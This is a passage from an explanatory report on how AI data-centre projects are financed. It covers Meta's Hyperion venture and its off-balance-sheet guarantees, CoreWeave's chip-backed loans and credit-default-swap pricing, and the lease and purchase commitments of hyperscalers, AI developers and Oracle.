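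Meta manages construction for the venture and must fund its 20% share of the development costs. In *Data center financing*, Hughes (2026) interviews Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, who says that Meta has also promised to cover construction overruns. That promise would help if the campus cost $30 billion instead of $27 billion, but it doesn't necessarily oblige Meta to finish a campus it has decided to abandon.

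In March, Meta put its maximum exposure to the Hyperion venture at $45.99 billion, made up of its existing stake, the initial leases, its future funding commitments and the full guarantee. Meta gives no separate amount for completing the project if Blue Owl's funds stop paying, or for repaying lenders if nobody completes it, so its published figures don't show who would bear those costs.

If work stopped with $12 billion of the borrowed money unspent and the unfinished buildings sold for $4 billion, lenders owed $27 billion would recover $16 billion and lose $11 billion, unless another promise by Meta covered the loss. S&P would hardly have rated the debt one notch below Meta's if Meta could leave this cheaply, so the private contracts probably contain stronger protection. A halt before opening is the hardest case to assess because those terms are not public.

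### Why the debt isn't on Meta's balance sheet

The first of two accounting questions is whether Meta must consolidate the venture, which means including all of the venture's assets and debts in its own accounts. Under US rules, Meta must do so if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance and a significant share of the gains or losses.

Meta argues that it doesn't control the most important decisions, which would be about finding new tenants and selling the buildings. Critics point out that Meta manages the construction, is the only tenant and guarantees most of the buildings' value. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning one that required especially difficult judgement. Another auditor might judge a similar deal differently.

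Meta doesn't record a lease as a liability until the lease begins. Even then, it can leave out the renewal periods until it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and it can leave out the guarantee until a payment is "probable". Meta considers a payment improbable, so it has recorded nothing for the guarantee.

If Meta leaves and the campus is worth more than the guaranteed minimum, Meta owes neither rent on a renewed lease nor a payment under the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of these liabilities is certain to arise, because Meta must either renew and pay rent or leave and honour the guarantee. This is nearly right, but it omits the case in which the campus holds enough value.

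S&P's defence depends on that possibility. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed minimum. S&P also thinks the venture's debt shouldn't count as Meta's, because Meta has enough freedom to leave. Beignet had hired S&P to assess the deal. Moody's, a rival agency, did not rate the bonds, and its analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was inconsistent with the expected economics.

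S&P's argument works in a strong market but not after an abrupt stop. The finished building in the earlier example lost almost two thirds of its value, and a similar fall here could take the data centre's value to the guaranteed minimum or below just when Meta wanted to leave. S&P has said it could change its treatment over time.

Treating the whole $27.3 billion as Meta's debt would overstate the risk to Meta, since the campus will probably be worth something. If there were a 10% chance that Meta would have to pay $15 billion, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion, but the accounts would show nothing because the payment wasn't probable. A reader can find the $28 billion minimum in the notes, but has to estimate both the chance of an exit and the likely price.

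### Who bought the bonds, and who sold them

The bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began, or about $10 per $100 of face value. If the bonds are repaid in equal instalments from 2029, a price of 110 implies a yield of roughly 5.6%. The early buyers therefore had an immediate profit worth nearly all of the extra percentage point that Meta was paying. The price was 107 in February 2026, according to Hughes.

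Investors seem to have thought they were lending to Meta and getting paid a little extra. Arun thinks they were treating the bonds as almost as safe as US Treasuries, but the price doesn't quite support that. MTS reports that the original yield was 2.25 percentage points above Treasuries, and a price of 107 would have lowered it by only about 0.7 points.

The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of the debt at a discount to the official issue price. *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌* (杨) reports that Pimco sold about $3 billion of it within six to eight months, when the bonds were trading above face value. By late October it had sold about half its holding. The bonds had recently fallen in price, as had debt for an Oracle campus in Michigan that Pimco had also sold.

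Pimco still had roughly $9 billion of the Hyperion debt, so its sales don't show that it expected a default. But the buyers took on the risk that the debt they bought would fall in price. A buyer who paid 110 cents on the dollar and later sold at 100 would lose 9% of their money, even if Meta never missed a payment.

In November Pimco suggested that the extra yield on AI bonds could shrink as data-centre construction slowed and companies issued less debt (观点新媒体, *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄*, 2026). A mild slowdown could help existing bondholders, because fewer new bonds would compete for buyers. An abrupt stop could hurt them if it made investors doubt Meta's ability to pay or the resale value of the campus.

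### Could Meta pay?

Meta could easily pay $15 billion today. At the end of March it had about $81 billion in cash and marketable securities, and its operations brought in $32.2 billion in the first quarter. But an exit payment wouldn't fall due until 2033 at the earliest, and Meta is spending the money quickly.

On 30 October S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative. Tuoi Tre News' *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026) reports that S&P expects Meta's spending to exceed the cash from its operations by $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027. S&P's threshold for the current rating is debt equal to a year's earnings, and it thinks Meta could exceed that as early as 2027. It also thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI. Meta disputes this and says it sees significant product and business opportunities.

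A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within two years. A one-notch cut would still leave Meta well within investment grade, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Meta also plans to sell $97.5 billion of shares, which would cover most of the $110 billion of deficits forecast for the two years. The sale would dilute its shareholders but help its lenders.

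S&P made the same change to its outlook on Beignet's debt and on the bonds of Sopaipilla, a vehicle that helps finance a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced the El Paso venture in July. Funds managed by BlackRock have the same role there as Blue Owl's funds have in Louisiana.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Debt vehicle | Beignet | Sopaipilla |
| Capacity | 2.06 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
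| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Initial guaranteed minimum | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Opening | 2029 | From 2028 |
| Lease | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Four years, renewable up to 20 |
| Guarantee period | 16 years | 16 years |

An investor who owns both sets of bonds depends on Meta as the tenant of both campuses. Meta's first exit dates are also only about a year apart, in 2032 and 2033. If Meta left both campuses and they sold for 40% of what they cost, the buyers would pay $16.4 billion. Based on the initial guaranteed minimums, Meta would owe $24.6 billion, though the guarantees would have fallen somewhat by then. Meta would also owe rent on its other leased data centres, and the utility supplying Hyperion would still have to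 pay for the power plants built to serve the campus.

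## What happens to loans secured on chips?

Lenders whose loans are secured on chips should get their money back if customers keep paying for the computing until the loan is repaid. If customers leave early, the lenders must sell or rent out the used chips, possibly when many others are doing the same. CoreWeave is the main test of these loans. Its unsecured bondholders would take losses before its chip lenders. In late November 2026, the price of insuring its debt implied about a two-in-three chance of default within five years, though that figure overstates what investors expect.

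### How a chip loan works

CoreWeave sets up a project company for each loan. That company buys the chips, and a customer such as Meta signs a take-or-pay contract to use them. The lenders pay out the money as the chips arrive, so bankers call this a delayed draw term loan. The customer's payments go first to the lenders' interest and principal, and CoreWeave gets what remains.

How much lenders advance depends on who the customer is. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that under one loan, lenders advance 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another. Press reports identify the customer as Microsoft for the first class and OpenAI for the second.

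Suppose a project company buys $1 billion of chips with $900 million of debt at 8% interest. The customer pays $350 million a year for five years, and electricity, rent and staff cost $80 million a year. The company repays $180 million of the loan each year plus interest, a total of $252 million in the first year and $194 million in the fifth. That leaves CoreWeave $18 million in the first year and $76 million in the fifth, after which it owns the chips free of debt.

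How safe the lenders are until the loan is repaid depends on how fast the chips lose value. The table compares the remaining debt with the chips' book value under the two lifetimes discussed earlier.

| End of year | Debt remaining | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $720 million | $833 million | $667 million |
| 2 | $540 million | $667 million | $333 million |
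| 3 | $360 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| 4 | $180 million | $333 million | Nothing |

If the chips last six years, the lenders always have enough collateral, at least on paper. If they last three, the collateral falls short from the end of the first year, and the lenders rely on the customer. The rating agency KBRA therefore considers whether another operator could take over and how quickly the loan shrinks, as well as the customer's contract.

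### How a customer can leave

If the customer in the example left after two years and the chips sold for 35% of their cost, the lenders would receive $350 million and lose $190 million. They would break even if the chips sold for 54% of their cost.

CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as committed take-or-pay, but customers have to pay only for capacity that CoreWeave makes available. Cape Fear Advisors found that OpenAI can end an order if an event outside CoreWeave's control delays it by 30 days, and can then recover any prepaid fees for services it hasn't received. Meta has a similar right to a refund after a delay, but CoreWeave has kept the length of that delay confidential.

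EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. This money reduces how much the company has to borrow. But if projects ran late, CoreWeave could owe some of it back to customers, and by then it may have spent the money on construction.

Several of the loans also contain a cash trap. If CoreWeave breaches a customer contract badly enough for the customer to leave, the project company stops passing spare cash to CoreWeave and holds it for the lenders. This protects the chip lenders but withholds cash from CoreWeave when it may need it most. As of late November, CoreWeave said it was meeting its loan conditions, and it had disclosed no triggered cash traps, refunds or terminations.

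CoreWeave may also become unable to run the chips while a customer is still willing to pay. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argues that lenders need the right to step in, a practical way to replace the operator, and enough cash to cover the interruption. A lender that simply repossessed the chips would lose the customer's payments.

Some chip leases commit the customer more firmly to paying. SpaceX rents chips from a company managed by Apollo and reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. Even so, notes backed by the lease yield 8.26%, more than CoreWeave's latest loan against a Meta contract, presumably because investors consider Meta a safer customer.

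### When the loan outlasts the contract

In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts that average about three years. Schmedders puts the gap between the loan and the contracts at about 24 months. CoreWeave can renew the contracts or rent the chips to someone else, subject to conditions in the loan agreement.

In the $1 billion example, $360 million of debt would remain after three years. A new customer would have to pay $289 million in the fourth year, or 83% of the original rent, to cover that year's debt payments and running costs. H100 rents fell by much more than 17% in a little over two years. If the new customer paid 40% less than the first and all the spare cash went to the lenders, the lenders would still be owed about $150 million at the end of the fifth year. The five-year-old chips would have to sell for 15% of their original cost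 to repay that debt.

*The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that investors are charging extra for this risk. The August loan costs 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 4.5 points for a May loan that had the same ratings but contracts lasting as long as the debt.

If CoreWeave repays the August loan evenly, the extra percentage point will add $78 million in interest over five years, and CoreWeave will still owe $1.04 billion when the average contract ends. The extra interest would cover an expected loss of 7.5% of that balance, such as a 15% chance of losing half of it. That seems low if rents could fall sharply. Investors may also have charged more in August for other reasons, such as worries about CoreWeave itself, so the price of the gap is uncertain.

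CoreWeave's largest customer contracts run for four or five years, while its building leases mostly run for 12 to 15. Bakshi Finance, working from CoreWeave's accounts, found more than $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of 2025. It separately lists a 393-megawatt site that will cost about $13.5 billion to $14.4 billion over 16 years. If the rent there is the same every year and the first customer stays for five years, CoreWeave will still owe $9 billion to $10 billion after that customer's contract ends.

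CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, defends shorter customer contracts by saying they earn more. The company charges over $40 million per megawatt a year for short contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million for contracts of four or five years. But short contracts are the first to end if demand falls. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* warns that fixed-capacity leases could leave the company paying for space its customers don't use.

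### Who loses first at CoreWeave

Bakshi Finance gives these figures for CoreWeave's main debts at the end of 2025:

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | What the lender can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip loans | $9.3 billion | 9–15% | The chips and customer payments |
| Equipment makers' financing | $4.2 billion | 10% | Usually the equipment |
| Unsecured bonds | $3.75 billion | 9–9.25% | What secured lenders leave |
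| Convertible bonds | $2.6 billion | 1.75% | The same, or shares if they choose |
| Credit line and a loan from Magnetar | $1.3 billion | 12% on the Magnetar loan | Depends on the agreement |

CoreWeave has since borrowed much more. Its total debt is now about $42.7 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Other published totals exceed $50 billion, probably because they include undrawn loans or other obligations. In its second-quarter results, CoreWeave reported raising more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible bonds. If it has repaid none of its earlier bonds of these types, it owes more than $16 billion of this riskier debt.

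CoreWeave's shareholders would lose first, then its unsecured bondholders, who lent to the parent company, and then its chip lenders. The parent has guaranteed most of the chip loans. If the chips sell for less than is owed on these loans, those lenders can claim the shortfall from the parent and compete with the bondholders for its assets.

Suppose CoreWeave owes $25 billion on chip loans and $15 billion on unsecured bonds. The chips and contracts fetch $20 billion, and the parent has another $3 billion of assets.

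| | Without a parent guarantee | With a parent guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Chip lenders receive | $20 billion (80%) | $20.75 billion (83%) |
| Bondholders receive | $3 billion (20%) | $2.25 billion (15%) |

The guarantee helps the chip lenders only slightly, but reduces what the bondholders recover by a quarter. In practice each loan has its own chips and customer, so one group of lenders could be repaid in full while another lost heavily.

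The $8.5 billion loan from March 2026 is an exception because the parent hasn't guaranteed it. It still received investment-grade ratings. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) describes this as a first for debt secured on computing hardware and a customer contract. The lenders were evidently relying on the customer, which press reports identify as Meta.

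A single customer that stops paying can still do a lot of damage to a borrower such as CoreWeave. Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, up from 62% the year before. Contracted future revenue is more spread out, with the largest customer accounting for at most 35% at the end of 2025, compared with 85% a year earlier. However, part of the new business comes from OpenAI, which has less money than Microsoft to keep paying for computing it doesn't need.

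### The bond fall of October 2026

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell sharply in mid-October. On 14 October, those it had sold in April at 9.75% interest traded at 81 cents on the dollar, a yield of more than 15%, and its shares fell 15.5%. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) quotes a bond manager who attributed the fall to fears that CoreWeave had borrowed too much too fast and might struggle to raise more.

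CoreWeave replied that it was confident in its funding and that its backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay, "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog was $104 billion at the time and had reached $132.5 billion, about three times the company's debt, by the third-quarter results in November.

This is a reasonable argument that CoreWeave can pay its debts if it can keep building. But the backlog is revenue before the costs of electricity, rent and staff, and some of it depends on data centres and chips that CoreWeave hasn't paid for yet. Analysts expect the company to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and use up more than $27 billion of cash. If lenders stopped lending, CoreWeave could cancel much of that spending, but it would also lose the revenue expected from the new sites.

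CoreWeave's third-quarter results supported both sides. Revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but interest cost $846 million and the company lost $709 million (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). It ruled out new unsecured debt for now, and one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026).

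The bonds kept falling after the results. By 25 November the April bonds were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielding 17.9%. They recovered somewhat the following week, when CoreWeave sold a $4.35 billion chip loan backed by a contract with Meta. Investors offered to lend more than $10 billion, and CoreWeave cut the interest rate from 3.25 to 3 percentage points above the benchmark.

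The loan will pay for Nvidia chips at a data centre in Dalton, Georgia. It has an investment-grade rating, although CoreWeave is rated junk. Banks first offered it at a yield of at least 7.6%, compared with about 16% on CoreWeave's unsecured 2032 bonds, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). Borrowing $4.35 billion at 16% instead would cost roughly $365 million more in the first year.

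The sale shows that CoreWeave can still borrow against a strong customer, but it is less reassuring for the bondholders, because every new chip loan gives other lenders the first claim on more of the business. CoreWeave told investors that the loan would cover more than 90% of the associated spending, so it has to find the rest elsewhere. If similar loans covered 90% of the $46 billion of spending expected in 2027, it would need $4.6 billion from customers, shareholders or its own earnings.

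### What the price of default insurance implies

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Five-year insurance against a CoreWeave default, bought through credit default swaps (CDS), cost 547 basis points a year at the end of June and 881 on 12 October. Within days the price had passed 1,000. An S&P Global analyst quoted in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) considers that level a general sign of credit distress. The price reached a record 1,314 on 25 November, which meant that insuring $10 million of debt cost $1.314 million a year. If CoreWeave defaulted and its bonds were then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of the insurance would pay $6 million.

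If the fee exactly matches the expected loss, it implies a default rate:

yearly default rate = yearly fee ÷ (1 − recovery rate) = 13.14% ÷ 0.6 = 21.9%

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−0.219 × 5) = 66.5%

The 21.9% is an annual rate that applies only while CoreWeave has not defaulted, so the implied chance of default in the first year is slightly lower, at about 20%. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gives a slightly different five-year chance, 68%, probably because of how it was calculated.

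The implied chance of default depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. A 40% recovery is a common assumption for unsecured bonds, but CoreWeave's bondholders might get less because other lenders have claims on most of its chips. The same fee implies a 56% chance of default if the recovery is 20%, and an 81% chance if it is 60%. A higher recovery raises the implied chance because each default costs the seller less, so it takes more defaults to justify the fee.

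The 66.5% also reflects a price rather than a forecast. Sellers want to be paid for the risk of a large loss at a time when their other investments are probably falling too. Demand from buyers can also raise the fee. DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, found more investors using swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle as protection. An investor with hard-to-sell private AI loans might buy a CoreWeave swap as the closest available hedge, even without expecting CoreWeave to default.

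If half of the 1,314 basis points were payment for these things, the expected chance of default over five years would be 42%. Nobody can observe the actual split. The fee fell by more than two percentage points in the first week of December, though it was still more than twice its June level. A fall from 1,314 to 1,100 basis points would reduce the implied chance of default from 66.5% to 60%.

### How much Nvidia's promise covers

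Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until early 2032 is worth $6.3 billion, about 15% of CoreWeave's debt. If a customer paying $2 billion a year left, Nvidia's money could replace that revenue for about three years. If all the customers left, the money would last less than four months, based on the $20–21 billion of annualised revenue that CoreWeave expects by the end of 2026.

Nvidia could easily afford this, since its data-centre division sells that much in about a week. But in a general stop its sales would fall too, and it might have to support other customers. CoreWeave would presumably have to keep its data centres running to be paid, because Nvidia has promised to buy computing. The promise is therefore better protection against losing one customer than against CoreWeave's own collapse.

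In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. The money would come from other investors, and Nvidia isn't guaranteeing $500 billion. Preliminary agreements usually don't oblige anyone to lend, so investors could refuse to finance new chips in a crisis. The plan would help existing lenders only if it brought in buyers for their loans or for the chips securing them.

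Nvidia is one of CoreWeave's largest investors, and CoreWeave's current customer contracts require Nvidia chips. If CoreWeave failed, Nvidia could lose its investment and a customer, and still have to pay for unsold computing capacity.

### The $35 billion vehicle for Anthropic's chips

Apollo's financing arm owns the project company that buys Google's chips for Anthropic. This project company depends less on the data-centre operator, and Broadcom's support covers its senior lenders but not its junior ones.

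Suppose the chips cost about as much as the $34.5 billion of debt, and Anthropic stops paying after two years. If the project company had been repaying all its lenders evenly over the five-year lease, it would still owe $18 billion to the senior lenders and $2.7 billion to the junior ones.

| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of cost ($20.7 billion) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
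| 35% of cost ($12.1 billion) | $5.9 billion | Nothing | $2.7 billion |
| 35% of cost, and Broadcom can't pay | Nothing | $5.9 billion | $2.7 billion |

Chicago Booth describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise to pay and the junior notes as a claim on the chips. Broadcom would have to pay when used AI chips were cheap, and it would probably be selling fewer new chips at the same time. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom with the bond insurers before 2008, whose guarantees were weakest in the conditions that triggered them.

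The comparison is incomplete because Broadcom has other businesses, so a $5.9 billion payment might hurt it without causing a default. The greater danger is that Broadcom will make many such guarantees. If it guaranteed $20 billion for each of the 20 gigawatts it hopes to help finance, its guarantees would total $400 billion, though the amount outstanding would shrink as customers paid their leases.

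### Bonds that depend on CoreWeave's rent

CoreWeave rents most of its buildings, and some of its landlords have borrowed against that rent. Applied Digital, a developer that leases a campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, to CoreWeave, sold $2.35 billion of junk-rated bonds in November 2025. The bonds pay 9.25% interest and fall due in 2030, while CoreWeave's leases there run for about 15 years. Applied Digital will therefore probably need to refinance, and new lenders will want to know whether CoreWeave can pay the rest of the rent.

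These bondholders have a claim on the building but usually not on the chips inside it. The chip lenders' collateral earns nothing without a building and electricity, so if Meta or Microsoft were still paying for computing at a site, those lenders would have good reason to make sure the rent was paid. If the customer had left, the lenders might remove the chips and leave the landlord with an empty building.

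If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the limit on lease claims would let a landlord claim only a small part of its lost rent. The landlord would have to repay its bondholders mainly by finding a new tenant or selling the building.

### If lenders call on every promise at once

These protections work best when one borrower is in trouble and the rest of the industry is healthy. The lender can then sell the chips to another neocloud, the landlord can find a new tenant, and Nvidia or Broadcom can pay from its profits.

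An abrupt stop makes all of these harder at the same time. Suppose five guarantors each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is one in 100,000 if their problems are unrelated, but 10% if all five depend entirely on demand for AI chips. The real figure is in between, since Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta have different businesses and much more cash than CoreWeave.

| Promise | If one borrower fails | If AI spending stops everywhere |
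|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's parent guarantee | Useful if its other projects make money | Weak, because the parent relies on cash from those projects |
| Nvidia's $6.3 billion | Could replace a medium-sized customer for years | Probably payable, but small compared with CoreWeave's debt |
| Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan | May provide buyers or new loans | Investors can decline to take part |
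| Broadcom's support, up to $29 billion | Should protect the senior lenders | Depends on Broadcom's other promises and earnings |
| CoreWeave's rent | Other tenants may want the building | Landlords may have a small claim and an empty building |

Chip lenders are therefore best protected when the borrower's customer has plenty of money from outside AI, the loan ends before that customer's contract does, and the chips are already running. The $4.35 billion loan backed by Meta's contract meets the first condition, but its lenders still depend on CoreWeave to install the chips at Dalton and keep them working.

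## What do the companies that signed the leases still owe?

Most lenders to data-centre projects rely on a tenant's rent, so they need the tenant to keep paying after it stops expanding. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could probably honour nearly all the commitments they have signed, though Meta would have little to spare in 2027. Oracle, SB Energy and Nscale are weaker because they depend heavily on OpenAI or Anthropic, which have promised to pay far more than they earn.

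### What the hyperscalers have signed

Early in 2026, Moody's put the hyperscalers' lease commitments at $970 billion, of which about $660 billion was off their balance sheets. The off-balance-sheet part has since doubled. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), published on the finance blog Second Order, counts about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started in the latest filings of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet's total grew by 53% in one quarter.

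A tenant pays no rent until the landlord hands over the building. Microsoft's leases start between its 2027 and 2034 financial years, and Meta's start between late 2026 and 2036. Oracle has the least time to prepare for the extra rent, because all of its leases start by its 2029 financial year.

The $1.3 trillion adds up payments due over many years without discounting them. If all the leases ran for 15 years from the start of 2029, the payments would be $87 billion a year, worth about $750 billion today at a 6% interest rate. That is close to the companies' ordinary debt. Lichtenberg reports that the seven largest AI firms, a slightly different group, are expected to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year.

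Purchase commitments have grown even faster. Moody's counted $1.57 trillion at the same five companies in September, up from $528 billion the year before, according to 杨 in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. Moody's added that not all of these commitments will result in cash payments.

The commitments in the table come from *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). The operating cash figures are estimates based on each company's recent results.

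| At 30 September 2026 | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $924 billion | $254 billion | $455 billion |
| Payable soon | $213 billion in 12 months | At least $78 billion in 15 months | $167 billion in 15 months |
| Operating cash over the same period | $169 billion | $212 billion | $164 billion |
| Leases not yet started | $131 billion | $165 billion | $356 billion |

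The companies count their commitments differently. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, and it counts the maximum when the price or quantity in a long-term contract can vary. Amazon counts the minimum and leaves out orders it can generally cancel. Microsoft publishes no total. Alphabet's method probably overstates its apparent shortfall of $44 billion. About $122 billion of its commitments are mainly open orders, and it could close the gap by cancelling some of them.

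Other commitments are harder to escape. Alphabet's energy contracts are generally take-or-pay and carry substantial termination fees. Meta describes its $455 billion in commitments as non-cancellable. It may owe up to $14.7 billion over five years under some of its other cloud deals, but would owe less if the provider sells the capacity to someone else.

### If Meta built nothing new

Meta has the least financial room of the three. It spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026), and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Its operations must have brought in about $32.8 billion, or $131 billion at an annual rate.

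The table assumes that Meta signed nothing more after September and kept earning cash at that rate. It also assumes that a fifth of Meta's new leases are in effect in 2027 and all of them from 2028, with an average term of 15 years. It spreads the purchases due after 2027 evenly over five years.

| | 2027 | Each year, 2028–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $131 billion | $131 billion |
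| Purchases already signed | $121 billion | $57 billion |
| Rent on new leases | $5 billion | $24 billion |
| Left over | $5 billion | $50 billion |

If a recession cut Meta's operating cash by 20%, the company would be $21 billion short in 2027 but have $24 billion left over in each later year. It could cover the shortfall from its savings, which stood at $81 billion in March, if it hasn't spent them by then.

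The table probably counts some costs twice, because Meta already pays for some cloud services out of its operating cash. But it leaves out dividends, replacements for worn-out servers, and a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has set aside an undisclosed amount for the penalty. The Hyperion guarantee would increase what Meta owes only if Meta left that campus.

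The result also depends on when Meta stops signing new commitments. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its accounts for March, lists $183 billion of unstarted leases and $238 billion of other commitments, or $421 billion in all. By September the total had risen to $810 billion, and another six months at that pace would add about $390 billion.

Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings said in October that the hyperscalers may carry more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

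### What the AI developers have promised

Anthropic has $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in that total. The $895 billion equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion per quarter.

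Anthropic is relying on continued growth. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic Is Betting Nearly $900 Billion That the AI Boom Won't Bust*, notes that its revenue was nearly twelve times as high as a year earlier. But Anthropic made a net loss of $23.3 billion in the quarter. If its revenue levelled off, it would probably need more money from investors or easier terms from its suppliers.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure included preliminary agreements as well as binding contracts, so OpenAI could presumably drop some of the commitments.

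### From OpenAI to Oracle to the site's lenders

In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue of $57 billion in its 2025 financial year. The computing needs about 4.5 gigawatts of power, so the price is roughly $13.3 million per megawatt a year, which is ordinary for a five-year contract.

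Oracle rents many of its sites for much longer than its contract with OpenAI lasts. In its accounts for November 2025, Oracle reported terms of 15 to 19 years for leases that hadn't started. It would therefore owe rent for about ten years or more after the contract ended, even if OpenAI had paid every bill.

In a one-gigawatt version of the 200-megawatt example, with the costs multiplied by five, OpenAI pays Oracle $13.3 billion a year. Oracle has bought $28 billion of chips and signed a 15-year lease at about $1 billion a year. The site's owner uses that rent to repay $9.75 billion of debt. If OpenAI stops paying after two years, Oracle has received $26.7 billion, which doesn't quite cover the chips, let alone the running costs, and it still owes about $13 billion in rent.

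The owner and its lenders lose nothing as long as Oracle pays the rent. The rent for all 4.5 gigawatts would be about $4.5 billion a year, which Oracle could probably afford, since its operations brought in about $21 billion in its 2025 financial year. Oracle would find it much harder to pay for the chips, which would cost $126 billion at $28 billion per gigawatt. Without OpenAI, it would also have to find new customers for them quickly.

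If Oracle went bankrupt and rejected the one-gigawatt lease, the limit on landlords' claims would reduce the owner's claim from $13 billion to about $2 billion. The owner's lenders would then depend mainly on a new tenant or a sale for repayment. Lenders to Oracle's landlords therefore have some exposure to OpenAI, even though they have no contract with it.

Investors already have doubts about one of the sites. 卜 reports in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑* that an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned 4.5-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, had fallen to between 89 and 91 cents on the dollar. At 90 cents, the loan is worth $1.8 billion less than its face value. If buyers expected to recover 60% of face value after a default and wanted no extra return for the risk, that price would imply a 25% chance of default.

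The reported reasons for the fall are mostly local. Residents object to the effects on water and air quality, and the state land office refused to approve a gas pipeline. The discount may therefore reflect doubt about whether the campus will open on time more than doubt about Oracle. The two risks are connected because Oracle starts paying rent only at handover.

### SB Energy and Nscale

SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, plans a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio with 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power. OpenAI will rent all of it directly, without a company like Oracle in between. SB Energy reportedly expects $439 billion of revenue over about 20 years from 2028, and it needs about $174 billion of capital. If the revenue arrived evenly, OpenAI would have to pay for eight years to match that sum, before interest and running costs.

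SB Energy had hoped to raise part of the money by selling shares. BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 66% in the first half of the year, but it has never operated a data centre. Banks couldn't find enough buyers at a valuation of $50 billion or more, so the sale slipped from September to October. It may now happen in December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

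Other companies have had similar trouble. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026) attributes this to fading interest in data-centre listings, volatile cloud shares and the jump in CoreWeave's bond yields. The Australian cloud company Firmus withdrew its share sale in October.

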